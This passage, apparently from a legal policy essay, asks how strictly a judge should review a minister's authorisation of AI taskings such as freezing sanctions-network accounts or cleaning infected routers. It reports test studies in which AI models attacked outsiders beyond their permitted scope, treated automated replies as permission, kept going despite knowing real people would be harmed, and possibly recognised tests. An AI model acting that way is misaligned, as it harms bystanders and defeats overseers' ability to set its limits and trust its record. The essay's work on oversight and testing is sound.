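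However, the example assumes the merits reviewer is good at finding unsound requests. He might not be if, like the deferential reviewer, he sees only the file the agency prepared. Suppose he stops 16 of the 40 instead of 28, but still refuses 36 sound requests because he is just as suspicious as before. He now stops only six more unsound requests than the deferential reviewer, and still refuses 27 more sound ones. Merits review would then be justified only if a wrong approval did more than 4.5 times as much harm as a wrong refusal.

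If a legislature makes the standard stricter without giving the judge more information, most of the additional refusals may be mistaken. An opposing lawyer, a technical adviser or a chance to question the analyst could help the judge tell bad requests from good ones. These would also help a judge who defers to the minister, but he would have less freedom to act on what he learned.

### Would ministers become less careful?

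The example also assumes that the minister works equally hard under either standard. But if a judge will decide the whole matter again, a busy minister may start to treat her own decision as a formality.

Suppose the minister does become less careful under merits review and stops only 30 of 100 unsound requests instead of 60. The other 70 reach the judge. If he still stops 70% of the unsound requests he sees, as when he stopped 28 of 40, he lets 21 through. A careful minister and a deferential judge together let through 30. Merits review therefore lets fewer through however careless the minister becomes, unless she stops none. In that case all 100 reach the judge and he lets through 30, so the two systems are equal.

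The minister's carelessness makes merits review harder to justify. When she stops 30 unsound requests, the strict system lets through only nine fewer than the deferential one, and it still refuses 27 more sound requests. Merits review would then be justified only if a wrong approval did more than three times as much harm as a wrong refusal.

A decline in the minister's care matters much more if the merits reviewer has a one-sided file and stops only 40% of the unsound requests that reach him. Merits review then stops more unsound requests than deferential review only if the minister stops more than 50 of the original 100. A small decline, from 60 to 50, would cancel the advantage.

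When Peter Kyle, a Labour MP, asked in March 2016 whether the prospect of judicial approval would affect a Home Secretary's approach, the former Home Secretary Charles Clarke replied, "I tend to doubt it", according to TheyWorkForYou. Clarke said that every Home Secretary he had discussed it with was very conscious of how serious these decisions were. John Reid agreed, and pointed out that ministers had already worked under some form of oversight for years.

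Both had signed warrants, so their opinion deserves attention. But neither had signed warrants that also needed a judge's approval, and former ministers are unlikely to tell Parliament that they would have been careless. Clarke was also talking about judicial review of his decisions. A minister has more reason to take less care if the judge will decide afresh, and Clarke did not say how he would have reacted to that.

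Clarke could recall only one request where he could not reach a confident view on necessity and proportionality. He doubted that anyone had properly weighed proportionality, and he refused the warrant. If other ministers' experience is similar, the minister in the example, who stops 60 requests in every 1,000, may be far stricter than real ministers. Officials probably remove most bad requests before a minister sees them, so the effect of merits review on officials could matter more than its effect on the minister.

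There is some American evidence that officials become more careful when they expect strict review. In Law & Liberty's *Do Judicial Deference Doctrines Actually Matter?*, Christopher Walker describes his survey of 128 people who draft rules for federal agencies. They thought a rule was more likely to survive in court under the deferential Chevron standard than under a stricter one. They also indicated, though less strongly, that their agencies interpreted statutes more aggressively when they expected the court to defer. If British officials behave similarly, a stricter commissioner would receive fewer unsound requests.

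The comparison with American agencies is imperfect because officials seeking a warrant have less to fear from a strict judge. An American agency that loses in court may suffer a public defeat after years of work. When a commissioner refuses a warrant, the public doesn't find out which warrant it was, and the officials can usually try again. If ministers refused fewer interception applications after a change to merits review while commissioners refused many more, that would suggest ministers were leaving the scrutiny to the commissioners.

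## Which parts of an AI tasking decision should the approver judge afresh?

The approver of an AI tasking decision can defer to the minister on some of her findings and decide others for himself, as American judges do when they authorise wiretaps. The usual reasons for deferring are that she knows more than he does or that she answers to voters. Where neither reason applies to a finding, he should decide it afresh.

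If a department wants an AI system to trace the accounts behind a sanctions-busting network and freeze them as it finds them, its minister has to reach seven conclusions before she can properly agree.

| What the minister must find | Does she know more than the approver? | Does she answer to voters for it? | What the approver should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The law lets the department freeze accounts this way | No | No | Decide afresh |
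| Stopping the network is important enough | Usually | Yes | Defer widely |
| These companies belong to the network | Yes, until she shows him the intelligence | No | Check the evidence, and give weight to inferences whose basis he can see |
| The system will trace and freeze those accounts and do nothing else | Rarely | No | Decide afresh |
| The effect on employees, suppliers and other customers is tolerable | No | No | Decide afresh |
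| No gentler method would work | About the operation, yes; about the system, rarely | No | Give weight to what she knows about the operation, and decide the rest afresh |
| The benefit justifies the harm | No | Only for how much the public interest matters | Decide afresh, giving weight to her view of the public interest |

The legal question may be harder than it looks. Suppose the statute lets the minister freeze an account when she has reasonable grounds to suspect its owner. She may not be able to use that power through a system that will pick accounts she has never heard of, because it is unclear who would then hold the suspicion.

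The minister also knows less about the targets than she would for a phone tap. She may have good intelligence on the first dozen companies, but the system will find the other accounts after she has signed. For those accounts, she can only predict that the system will choose correctly, and her intelligence on the dozen companies does not support that prediction.

The less intrusive alternative to an AI tasking is often the same system with less freedom. For example, the system could trace a network's accounts and leave an official to freeze each one. The judge should give weight to what the minister's officials say about how fast the network moves its money, because they probably know this better than he does. But the department can test whether an official could keep up with the system, so the judge need not accept its view on that without evidence.

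### Will the system stay within its task?

Courts defer to ministers most on predictions, such as how Iran will react to a dissident's visit, but the approver has less reason to defer to a minister's prediction about an AI system. Testers can run the system five hundred times, at least in simulation, and count the results, which nobody can do with Iran's reaction. A minister who hasn't seen such tests usually has no experience or secret source to make up for them.

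Test results so far give her little reason for confidence. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, reported that every model in its security exercises sometimes tried to reach its goal by doing something out of bounds or expressly forbidden (Axios, *AI's alarming new skill*, 2026).

In September the institute published a more detailed study of GPT-6 Astra, then the flagship model of the American company OpenAI. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, set the model difficult exercises in a simulation and told it which targets were in scope. In more than a quarter of the runs it attacked outsiders, although nobody had asked it to. An earlier OpenAI model did so in about one run in sixteen, and an older one, which was tested less, never did.

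The researchers then added a sentence saying that anything not on the list was out of scope. In the ten scenarios that had caused the most trouble, attacks on outsiders fell from about half of the runs to fewer than one in ten. So an approver can reduce the risk a good deal by insisting on careful wording, but he can't remove it. If each run carried an independent 8% risk, a department that ran the system ten times would have about a 57% chance of at least one attack on an outsider. These were the worst scenarios, so ordinary tasks should carry a lower risk.

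Astra often asked for permission before it went outside its limits, but received only a stock reply, of a kind common in automated testing, telling it to use its best judgement. In those ten scenarios, it treated the reply as consent in more than two runs out of five. If a minister assures the approver that the system will check with an official before doing anything unusual, the approver should ask whether an official will be available at any hour and what the system does if nobody answers.

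OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published at the model's release, is more favourable. It reports that Astra stays within its authorised scope better than its predecessor. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many warnings for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. Six days later, OpenAI added that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

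Both findings may be right. OpenAI's coding tasks were presumably more routine, whereas AISI chose hard exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and the internet appeared to be open. A minister could cite OpenAI as evidence that the new model keeps to its task better than the old one, and a critic could cite AISI as evidence of the reverse. An approver who asks only whether a reasonable minister could believe OpenAI would probably have to accept the minister's claim. One who decides for himself would ask which tests were more like freezing bank accounts, and might conclude that neither set was much like it.

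Models also differ greatly. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports similar simulations run on eight models from OpenAI and Anthropic, another American developer. The worst model tried to complete an attack on an outsider in more than half of the runs, and two never did. An approver therefore needs evidence about the system the department intends to use, because evidence about AI in general is of little use.

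He also can't rely on what the system tells the department. The same researchers recreated an incident from AISI's own testing, in which a model had acted against real people outside the exercise. Six of the seven models tested often carried on in circumstances where, when asked separately, they said this would harm real people. The size of the gap between their answers and their actions depended partly on how the researchers worded the question.

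Good results also need explaining, because models held back for different reasons. Some mostly said that the attack was out of scope or harmful, but others had mostly run into practical obstacles. A system that stops only because of obstacles might not stop in a live operation that has fewer of them. Anthropic's newer models did much better than the worst performer, which was also an Anthropic model, but they more often suspected that the exercise was a test of their conduct. The researchers could not tell how much of the improvement was real.

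Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, found the original incident entirely unsurprising because AISI had given the models internet access and switched off the safeguards meant to block attacks. The safeguards were also off in the later simulations, so the results do not show how often a fully protected system would misbehave. This is a fair reason not to apply the figures directly to a government department, but it helps the minister only if she can show that her own system will have effective safeguards and no more access than it needs.

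Departments can be wrong about what an AI system can access. Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models were told they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had connected them. In December, Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported a similar error at AISI. The institute had built a simulated company network with help from a specialist firm, and the National Cyber Security Centre had helped review the network's security design, but a mistake in one router still gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. An approver should therefore ask who checked the system's access and how, even when experts assure him it is correct.

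The approver might want far more than 50 test runs before accepting that a system stays on its task. A system that strays in 6% of runs would still complete 50 runs without straying about one time in twenty (0.94 to the power of 50 is about 0.045), so 50 clean runs cannot confidently rule out a rate just below 6%. Showing with about the same confidence that the system strays less than once in a thousand runs would take some 3,000 clean runs. Even those would be weak evidence if they were unlike the real operation, or if the system detected that they were tests.

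The approver need not demand 3,000 runs for every tasking. If an official confirms each freeze and can lift it within the hour, an occasional mistake does limited harm. The approver should want far more evidence before letting a system take irreversible action on its own.

A judge can decide the point afresh without producing his own technical forecast, because the department has to persuade him. It should preferably do so with tests of the same version of the system, using the same tools and safeguards, on work similar to what it proposes. His approval should lapse if the department changes the model. In AISI's December tests, a newer version of Astra typically broke into the simulated network in about 15 hours, while the September version took about 43, so tests of the older version would have been a poor guide to what the newer one could do.

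### Guidance on proportionality when AI does the work

British guidance helps an approver assess the intrusion and the effect on other people more than it helps with the system's conduct. *Privacy Intrusion and National Security in the Age of AI* (Janjeva, Calder and Oswald, 2023) sets out a framework for assessing how far automated analysis intrudes on privacy. Its six factors include the datasets, the results and the part that people play. The study came from CETaS, a security research centre at the Alan Turing Institute, and one of the three researchers explained in The Herald that they had consulted officials, people in national security and policing, and outside lawyers.

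IPCO's Technology Advisory Panel, the experts who advise the commissioners, built on this framework in its *AI Proportionality Assessment Aid* (2025). The aid lists questions for four stages in the life of an AI model: the original idea, training and testing, operation, and the use of the results. The panel says the aid is neither the legal test of proportionality under the 2016 Act nor IPCO policy. The aid also sets no standard of review, so a commissioner who uses it still has to decide how far to trust the minister's answers.

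Many of the panel's questions would suit an approver who decides afresh, because a department can answer them with documents. The panel asks why AI is more appropriate than a simpler automated method, who may change the system's settings and when, and whether an operator can halt the work partway through. It also asks whether people can realistically check the results, given how many there are and how fast they arrive.

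One of its questions, about the impact of false positives, can change the answer on proportionality. Suppose the system examines 100,000 accounts, of which 200 belong to the network. It finds 190 of those and wrongly flags one in 200 of the other 99,800, or 499 accounts. The system would freeze 689 accounts, and about 72% of them would belong to people who had nothing to do with the network. A minister who has read only that the system finds 95% of the network's accounts does not know this. An approver who asks for both error rates can work it out in a minute without deciding any question of security policy.

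The panel wrote the aid mainly for models that analyse data, and none of its questions covers whether a system might do something nobody asked for. The closest question is whether human judgement is involved when one system's results trigger further data collection or another AI tool. That is enough for a model that only ranks suspicious accounts for an official to review, because its mistakes have no further effect unless the official acts on them. For a system that freezes the accounts itself, the approver would also have to ask whether it might do something nobody asked for.

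The panel also asks whether more intrusion during training or testing could reduce intrusion in operation. For an AI tasking, this could create a conflict, because the realistic tests needed to protect people from a faulty system might use real bank records and so intrude on their privacy. An approver who demands better tests should ask what data the department would use for them.

### Could the system refuse an unlawful order?

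Some researchers hope to build restraint into the system. *Think Before You Act* (2026) describes "law-following AI", the idea that language models are well suited to reasoning about legal limits because they can do so in ordinary language. If that worked reliably, a system might refuse to freeze accounts that the statute did not cover, whoever gave the order.

Fresh judgment by the approver would become more valuable as governments gave AI more of their work. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) suggests, for example, that AI agents could detect fraud in public services and payments. A human official can object to an unlawful order or resign, and a government that replaces officials with software loses that check unless the software also refuses such orders.

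The claim that a system will obey the law needs the same kind of proof as the claim that it will stay within its task. AISI's results are a reason for caution. Astra often reasoned about what was in scope and then sometimes attacked targets it had itself classified as out of scope, so the ability to reason about a limit is evidently not enough to make a system respect it.

Law-following AI, as *Think Before You Act* presents it, concerns how the system should behave and doesn't set a standard for reviewing the minister who gives the order. An instruction that looks lawful may rest on weak intelligence or a poor estimate of who will suffer, and the system may have no way to discover either. The approver would still have to examine both the intelligence and the estimate.

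### The case for deferring to the minister

A minister may have secret intelligence that no test could supply. A source inside the network might report that it is about to pay for missile parts, and officials who have dealt with him for years can help her judge his reliability. The approver should give real weight to her view of why the network matters and who belongs to it, once he has seen the evidence for that view.

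The source knows nothing about the software, though. Secret information would help the minister judge the software only if the agencies had already used or tested it in secret. Their record with it could be better evidence than any public simulation, and she should show it to the approver. Secrecy is no obstacle, because commissioners already read secret files. They also have expert advisers who handle such material. Much of the panel's advice is too sensitive to publish, according to IPCO's page on its *Technology Advisory Panel*.

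Her argument from speed is better. The network could empty an account in minutes, while a single run of AISI's December exercise typically took the faster model 15 hours. An approver who insisted on new tests for every tasking would make the department miss many chances. The department can avoid most of this delay by testing the system in advance. The approver then only has to check that the new job resembles the ones in the tests.

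That will not help in a kind of emergency nobody prepared for. The law could then let the minister act first and seek approval afterwards, as the 2016 Act does for urgent warrants. But later review is less useful for some AI taskings, because a judge can order an agency to delete a recording but can't revive a small company that went bankrupt because it could not pay its staff.

Urgency also belongs in the final balance. The panel's *Proportionality aide memoire* (2022), which deals with privacy and data analysis, includes the urgency of the need and the gravity of the possible harm under a factor that it says usually carries more weight. A judge who accepts that delay would do serious harm can approve a risk that he would otherwise refuse, but he should not treat the risk as smaller because the minister's request is urgent.

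Judges' lack of technical training is a more serious problem. A judge who misreads a test could block a sound operation. Even the Dutch board, which includes a technical expert, once misunderstood a request so badly that a court annulled its decision. But most ministers are not engineers either. They can draw on their department's specialists, but the specialists who know the system best may well be the ones who want to use it.

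An independent adviser can tell the approver whether the tests resembled the task, whether there were enough of them, and whether a known weakness matters for this operation, but can't promise that the system won't fail in a new way. AISI calls detecting failures that earlier models have not shown "an urgent and open technical question", according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

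A judge with only one adviser, and no expert on the other side, may also end up deferring to the adviser instead of the minister. That is still an improvement if the adviser is competent and has no stake in the operation. When a mistake could do great harm, it would be worth paying for a second adviser whose job is to look for reasons to refuse approval.

Testing can do least to answer the argument that the approver should defer to the minister because she is democratically responsible. Test runs can't settle how many innocent people's accounts the state should risk freezing to keep weapons from a hostile army, because that is partly a political question. The minister should therefore say how much risk she thinks the aim justifies, and the approver should give weight to her opinion when he finally decides whether the risk is justified.

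But the judge should decide for himself how large the risk is. Suppose the minister would accept one wrongful freeze in every hundred and believes the system meets that limit, but tests show that closer to one in three freezes is wrongful. If the judge defers to her estimate, he approves an operation she would have thought unacceptable. By correcting it, he gives effect to her political judgement about how much risk to accept.

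*UK Public Attitudes to National Security Data Processing*, another Turing Institute report, found that the public does not see automated processing as inherently less intrusive than human processing, and treats strong oversight as a top priority. This is evidence against another argument she might make, that voters want less scrutiny when a machine does the searching because no official reads their bank statements. People understood very little about the existing oversight bodies, so their answers don't show support for any particular standard of review. Oswald, who co-wrote the 2023 framework, told Computer Weekly that collecting data without consent is always intrusive, even if no person ever sees it.

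The minister's accountability is also weaker for things the system does without instructions. She can defend her choice of the network as a target, and voters can judge whether it was a good one. If the system then freezes a hospital's account, she can truthfully tell Parliament that she never chose to do that. She would still have to explain why she used the system, but by then it would be too late for the approver to ask whether it was likely to act only against the network.

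## How would the rival standards decide the same AI request?

In this invented case, a foreign state's hackers have infected 40,000 routers in British homes and small businesses. A cyber agency wants to use AI agents, systems that carry out a series of steps on their own, to log in to the routers and remove the malware. The job would take about a week, and nobody would ask the owners, who have done nothing wrong, for permission.

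The agency's application gives the minister three main facts:

- Intelligence suggests that the hackers will use the routers to attack hospital networks in about three months.
- The agency tested the agents in 200 runs, each on a batch of 100 simulated routers. In three runs the agents acted on a device that was not on the permitted list. The engineers report no lasting damage, but the application doesn't describe what the agents did.
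- Internet companies could instead ask the owners for consent and clean the routers one by one. This would take eight weeks and reach 60% of them, or 24,000.

The application rejects the consent method because the remaining 16,000 routers would be enough for a serious attack. The minister agrees and finds the tasking necessary and proportionate.

A commissioner would probably not see this request today. Hacking warrants under the 2016 Act are for obtaining information. IPCO explained in its report on 2017 that the intelligence agencies in some circumstances use the Intelligence Services Act 1994 instead when they want to alter a device. No commissioner has to approve those warrants. The example therefore assumes that Parliament has required a judge to approve AI taskings.

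### What three failures in 200 runs imply

Three failures in 200 runs is a sample rate of 1.5%. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from roughly 0.3% to 4.3%. A true rate below 0.3% would produce three or more failures less than one time in forty, and a true rate above 4.3% would produce three or fewer just as rarely.

Cleaning 40,000 routers in batches of 100 takes 400 runs. At the sample rate of 1.5%, the agents would leave the permitted list in about six of those runs, though the interval extends from one to 17. The chance that they leave it at least once is more than 99% at the sample rate and about 70% at the bottom of the interval. So the approver can't know how often the agents will leave the list, but he should expect it to happen. These figures assume that real routers are like the simulated ones and that one failure doesn't make another more likely.

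He also has to know what the agency counts as a run. If each test had covered a single router, the same 1.5% would mean about 600 failures across the operation rather than six.

### The approver's reasoning under each standard

Under the Wednesbury test, the approver asks whether the minister considered what mattered and could reasonably reach her answer. Officials described the consent method and the three runs in the application, and a reasonable minister can rely on her engineers when they report no lasting damage. The approver may think she took the three runs too lightly, but he approves the operation because the application mentioned them. If officials had left them out and he found out, he could refuse the same operation because she had missed something important.

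A commissioner who follows the 2018 notice on section 23 judges proportionality for himself but gives the minister a very wide margin on national security aims. Because the technique is new, he looks closely and asks what the agents did in the three runs. Suppose the agency replies that each time the agents followed the malware onto a laptop or camera in the same home. He weighs about six such incidents against an attack on hospitals and finds the balance fair. Consent alone would not be enough if 16,000 infected routers could still do serious harm. He gives great weight to the minister's view on whether they could, and probably approves the request.

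A commissioner who approves the request does so because the consent method would leave 16,000 routers infected. A colleague applying the same notice might ask why the agency had not made the agents safer before using them, and refuse.

On full merits review, the approver finds the intelligence about an attack on hospitals thin. He also worries that people will ignore official security warnings if they learn that the agency has been secretly logging in to their routers. He would use the consent method now and decide about the other routers in eight weeks. If he then let the agents clean the remaining 16,000, they would need 160 runs instead of 400, and would probably stray in two or three of them. He refuses the application, and his decisive reason is that consent would reach 24,000 routers. Another judge applying the same standard could read the same file, think eight weeks too long to wait,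 and approve the application.

Under the split standard, the approver decides for himself what the law means, how the system will behave and whether less intrusive means are available, but gives the minister some leeway on how serious the threat is. Suppose the law lets the agency alter only the routers on its list. The agents will then almost certainly do something the law doesn't allow. The approver doesn't defer to the minister on how often this will happen, because tests can measure it.

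The approver asks whether the agency could use the same agents with less freedom. The engineers say they could build a filter, outside the agents' control, that blocks any command to a device not on the list. Building and testing it would take two weeks. The approver accepts the minister's assessment that the hackers will attack in about three months. Because that leaves time for the filter, he refuses the application as it stands. He would approve it with the filter if the agency completed about 1,200 test runs without a failure, which would show with 95% confidence that the agents stray in fewer than one run in 400.

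| Standard | Agents as tested | Agents with a tested filter | Fact that decides the original request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wednesbury | approve | approve | The application mentioned the three runs and the consent method |
| Section 23 as the commissioners read it | probably approve | approve | Consent would leave 16,000 routers infected |
| Full merits | refuse | refuse for now | Consent would reach 24,000 routers, and he prefers to try it first |
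| Split | refuse | approve | A filter would take two weeks, and the minister expects three months |

Adding the filter changes the decision only under the split standard. The judge applying full merits review still refuses because he objects to the plan itself. The other two approvers would have let the agency proceed without the filter.

### How Parliament worded the test for journalists' sources

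A drafter could also borrow other tests from the 2016 Act. Section 77 applies when a public authority wants communications data, such as a record of whom a reporter has phoned, to identify or confirm a journalist's source. Unless there is an imminent threat to life, the authorisation takes effect only when a commissioner approves it.

Under section 77 of the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, the commissioner may approve "if, and only if" he considers that the authorisation had reasonable grounds when an official granted it and still does. He must have regard to the public interest in protecting the source, and to the need for another, overriding public interest before an authority tries to identify that source. If he refuses, he may also quash the authorisation.

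The words "if, and only if" mean that the commissioner can't approve a request until he is persuaded, whereas section 23 requires him to review the minister's conclusions but doesn't specify what he should do if he is still in doubt.

Section 77 also requires the commissioner to consider the facts as they stand on the day he decides. Suppose that after the minister approved the router operation, the agency ran 100 more tests and the agents strayed in five. The total would now be eight in 300, or 2.7%. A commissioner applying section 77 would have to take the new results into account. Under section 23, the government could argue that he is reviewing what the minister concluded on the evidence she had.

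But under section 77 the commissioner asks whether there are reasonable grounds for considering the legal requirements satisfied, rather than deciding everything afresh. There can be reasonable grounds on both sides of a question, and the engineers' report of no lasting damage might provide them here. Labour's milder amendment of 2016 had the same limitation. Section 77 is also an imperfect precedent for reviewing a minister, because the commissioner reviews an official's decision.

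Parliament went further in 2024 with a new section 154, which applies when an agency wants to identify a journalist's source by searching communications it has intercepted in bulk. Under *Part 6 Bulk warrants*, the Investigatory Powers Commissioner may approve the search only if he considers that the public interest in the information outweighs the public interest in confidentiality, and that "there are no less intrusive means" by which the agency could reasonably obtain the information. He has no minister's conclusions to review, so he decides both questions himself. A drafter who wanted an approver to decide afresh whether less intrusive means would work could copy this almost word for word.

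Both sections make exceptions for emergencies. In an urgent case under section 154, a senior official can approve the search in the commissioner's place. Section 77 doesn't specify who decides whether a threat to life is imminent, but presumably the authority that wants the data does. If an AI statute copied that exception, the agency in the router case could cite the danger to hospital patients and start without a judge's approval. The drafter would need to define "imminent", perhaps in hours, and require a judge to check afterwards whether the emergency was real.

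### Four draft clauses

These clauses are invented, although the section 23 clause closely follows the Act.

> **Wednesbury clause.** The approver must approve the tasking unless no reasonable minister could have authorised it.

The section 23 clause requires the approver to apply the principles of judicial review when reviewing the minister's conclusions about whether the tasking is necessary and proportionate.

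> **Merits clause.** The approver must decide whether the tasking should go ahead, and may approve it only if he would have authorised it himself.

> **Split clause.** (1) The approver must approve the tasking if, and only if, the department satisfies him that (a) the law allows it; (b) the system will keep to its task, or depart from it so rarely and with so little harm that the risk is acceptable; (c) no less intrusive means would reasonably achieve the aim; and (d) the benefit justifies the harm. (2) He must accept the minister's written assessment of how serious the threat is and how soon it may materialise, unless the evidence could not reasonably support that assessment.

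The merits clause gives the approver more power than Starmer sought with "determine", because it lets him refuse a lawful tasking when he prefers another plan. In the router case, Starmer's version would probably give the same result as the split clause if the judge believed the minister about the threat.

The split clause is closest to a scheme that David Anderson proposed in Chapter 14 of his 2015 report on surveillance law. The Secretary of State would have certified that a warrant was required for defence or foreign policy, and a commissioner could have departed from the certificate only on judicial review principles. Anderson called this "an extremely high test in practice". He found it hard to imagine a refusal unless, for example, there was no evidence at all that the warrant might achieve its aim. The commissioner would have decided proportionality himself. Anderson did not propose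 the clause's separate finding on how a system would behave, which is invented. He confined the certificate to defence and foreign policy because he saw domestic terrorism as a matter of crime, on which ministers need no such protection.

The RUSI panel would have left more to ministers. Its Independent Surveillance Review, also from 2015, agreed that judges are best suited to applying legal tests, but considered ministers best placed to judge necessity and proportionality "as they relate to national security". On that view, the minister in the router case could claim a margin on whether two weeks' delay was acceptable, as well as on how dangerous the hackers were. If a statute gave her a margin "on national security" without further detail, it would be unclear which of the two views applied.

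### What "review the conclusions" hides

Under the section 23 clause, the minister in the router case concludes that the tasking is necessary and proportionate, but she reaches no conclusion about whether the agents will stay on the list. She may have assumed that 1.5% meant one or two incidents, or 600, or she may not have thought about it. The approver sees only that she agreed with the application, so if her overall answer looks sensible, he may never discover a mistake in the reasoning behind it.

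The drafter can fix this by listing the findings the minister must make and requiring a reason for each. In the router case, she would have to write down how many times she expected the agents to stray and why she thought that acceptable. This would improve even the Wednesbury clause, because if she wrote "one or two" when a test result implied six, the judge could refuse the request on the ground that her reasoning was wrong.

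The Wednesbury clause also gives officials an incentive to leave things out, because a minister whose officials tell her very little can still act reasonably on what she knows. Adding the words "on the information she had or ought to have obtained" would help, but the approver would still need to learn what was missing.

The merits clause leaves less hidden, because the minister's reasoning no longer matters. Its loophole is the word "should", which lets the approver refuse for any reason he thinks good, including a view about public trust that he has no special ability to judge. Section 77 has a similar but smaller loophole, because it provides that the commissioner "may" approve if the conditions are met, so he could argue that he is still free to refuse. The split clause rules out that argument by using "must".

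### Who has to prove the case?

In ordinary judicial review, the challenger normally has to show what is wrong with a decision. A warrant has no challenger, and section 23 doesn't specify who loses when the evidence is evenly balanced. A court considering privacy would normally expect the state to justify the interference. That is a good reason to place the burden on the minister, but the drafter should make this explicit.

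Judges who issue ordinary search warrants already decide for themselves. Guidance for judges in Northern Ireland (Judiciary NI, 2017) advises them to ask the officer to explain how the application meets each condition in the statute. The judge must personally be satisfied that there are reasonable grounds, and a senior officer's approval is never enough. A minister has more authority than a police inspector, but her signature on the router application is no better evidence of what the agents will do.

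In the merits clause, "only if" puts the burden on the department, while "must approve unless" in the Wednesbury clause requires the approver to find the fault. Neither the merits clause nor the split clause defines how sure the approver must be, so under the split clause a judge could demand near certainty before he was "satisfied" that the agents would rarely stray. For a past event, such as whether the agency ran 200 tests, the drafter could require proof on the balance of probabilities. For a risk, the approver should estimate its size and range from the evidence, as with the 0.3% to 4.3%, and then decide whether the state should take it. If he asked only whether each run would more likely than not stay on the list, agents that strayed in 40% of runs would pass.

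Placing the burden on the department helps less if nobody tests its claims. JUSTICE (2016), a law reform charity, proposed giving commissioners access to security-vetted special advocates, lawyers who would represent the interests of the person under surveillance and the public interest in privacy. In the router case, an advocate for the owners would ask to see the logs of the three runs before accepting that the agents had done no lasting damage. The proposal could be added to any of the four clauses.

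### May the approver attach conditions?

The judge in the router case might want to approve the request only on condition that the filter is used. Section 23 does not expressly let him impose that condition. By contrast, section 55 lets the Investigatory Powers Commissioner impose conditions on how an agency uses or keeps a suspect's intercepted exchanges with a lawyer, and section 154 gives him a similar power over journalists' material. A court could infer that Parliament deliberately left conditions out of section 23.

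Commissioners can get much the same result informally. According to IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s Annual Report 2019*, applicants occasionally withdrew a request after a commissioner asked for more information. Commissioners and IPCO's specialists also gave non-binding views on novel techniques before a formal application. The cyber agency might therefore learn early that a filter would help and include it in the application. This is quick, but outsiders would not know that the commissioner had asked for the filter, and the filter would bind the agency only if the warrant required it.

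An express power to attach conditions is better, but it needs limits. A judge who could attach any condition he liked could require the owners' consent, which would turn the split clause into merits review. So the clause should allow only conditions that he needs in order to be satisfied on the points he decides. Canada's Intelligence Commissioner kept to a similar limit in 2024. A judge might also approve a doubtful operation with a weak condition because that is easier than refusing.

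The statute should also set out what happens if the agency breaks a condition. The simplest rule is that the approval lapses and the agents stop until the judge has looked again.

Sections 55 and 154 let the commissioner hear from an "affected party" before he decides on conditions. Section 55 defines the affected parties as whoever decided to issue the warrant and whoever it is addressed to, which leaves out the person whose secrets are at stake. Under the same definition, the minister and the agency in the router case would get another chance to speak, but the owners would not be heard. A drafter who copies this power should add the special advocate to the definition.

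### What if the evidence is missing?

The router file has two gaps. The agency knows what the agents did in the three runs but left it out of the application. Nobody knows yet how the agents will behave on real routers.

The approver can ask the agency to fill the first gap. If it doesn't answer, the Wednesbury clause probably still leads to approval, because the minister had the engineers' assurance. The result under section 23 is less certain, although the commissioners' refusals of vague police hacking applications in 2019 offer some precedent for refusing over an unexplained gap. Under the split clause, the approver must refuse if the missing answer could change the result, because the department has not satisfied him. The merits clause also allows a refusal, but it lets him fill the gap with a guess, so the drafter should require him to decide on the evidence before him.

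Always counting missing evidence against the department would go too far for the second gap. It would block every new system, because none has a record of real use before it is first used. The approver could instead set a small trial as a condition, in which the agents clean 1,000 routers and then stop while an independent engineer checks the logs.

Such a trial has only ten runs, however. If the agents still strayed in 1.5% of runs, there would be about an 86% chance that they strayed in none of the ten. The trial could show that real routers are very different from the simulated ones, but it could not replace the 1,200 test runs.

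### Can the minister relabel the question?

The main loophole in the split clause is that the minister controls the assessment of the threat. She could write that "any delay would be unacceptable", and so decide for the approver whether the agency has time to build the filter. The clause should therefore confine her assessment to what the hackers can do, how likely they are to do it, and when. The approver would then decide whether a particular response would be quick enough.

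The minister could still change the date by submitting a new assessment that the hackers will attack within ten days. The approver would have to accept that assessment if the evidence could reasonably support it, and the filter would then come too late. He would weigh about six stray runs against an attack on hospitals, and might well approve the agents as they are. That is the right result if the intelligence has changed, but not if officials moved the date to avoid building the filter. The clause could require her to attach her earlier assessments and explain any difference. The approver would then see that she had recently expected the attack in three months, and could ask what new intelligence she had.
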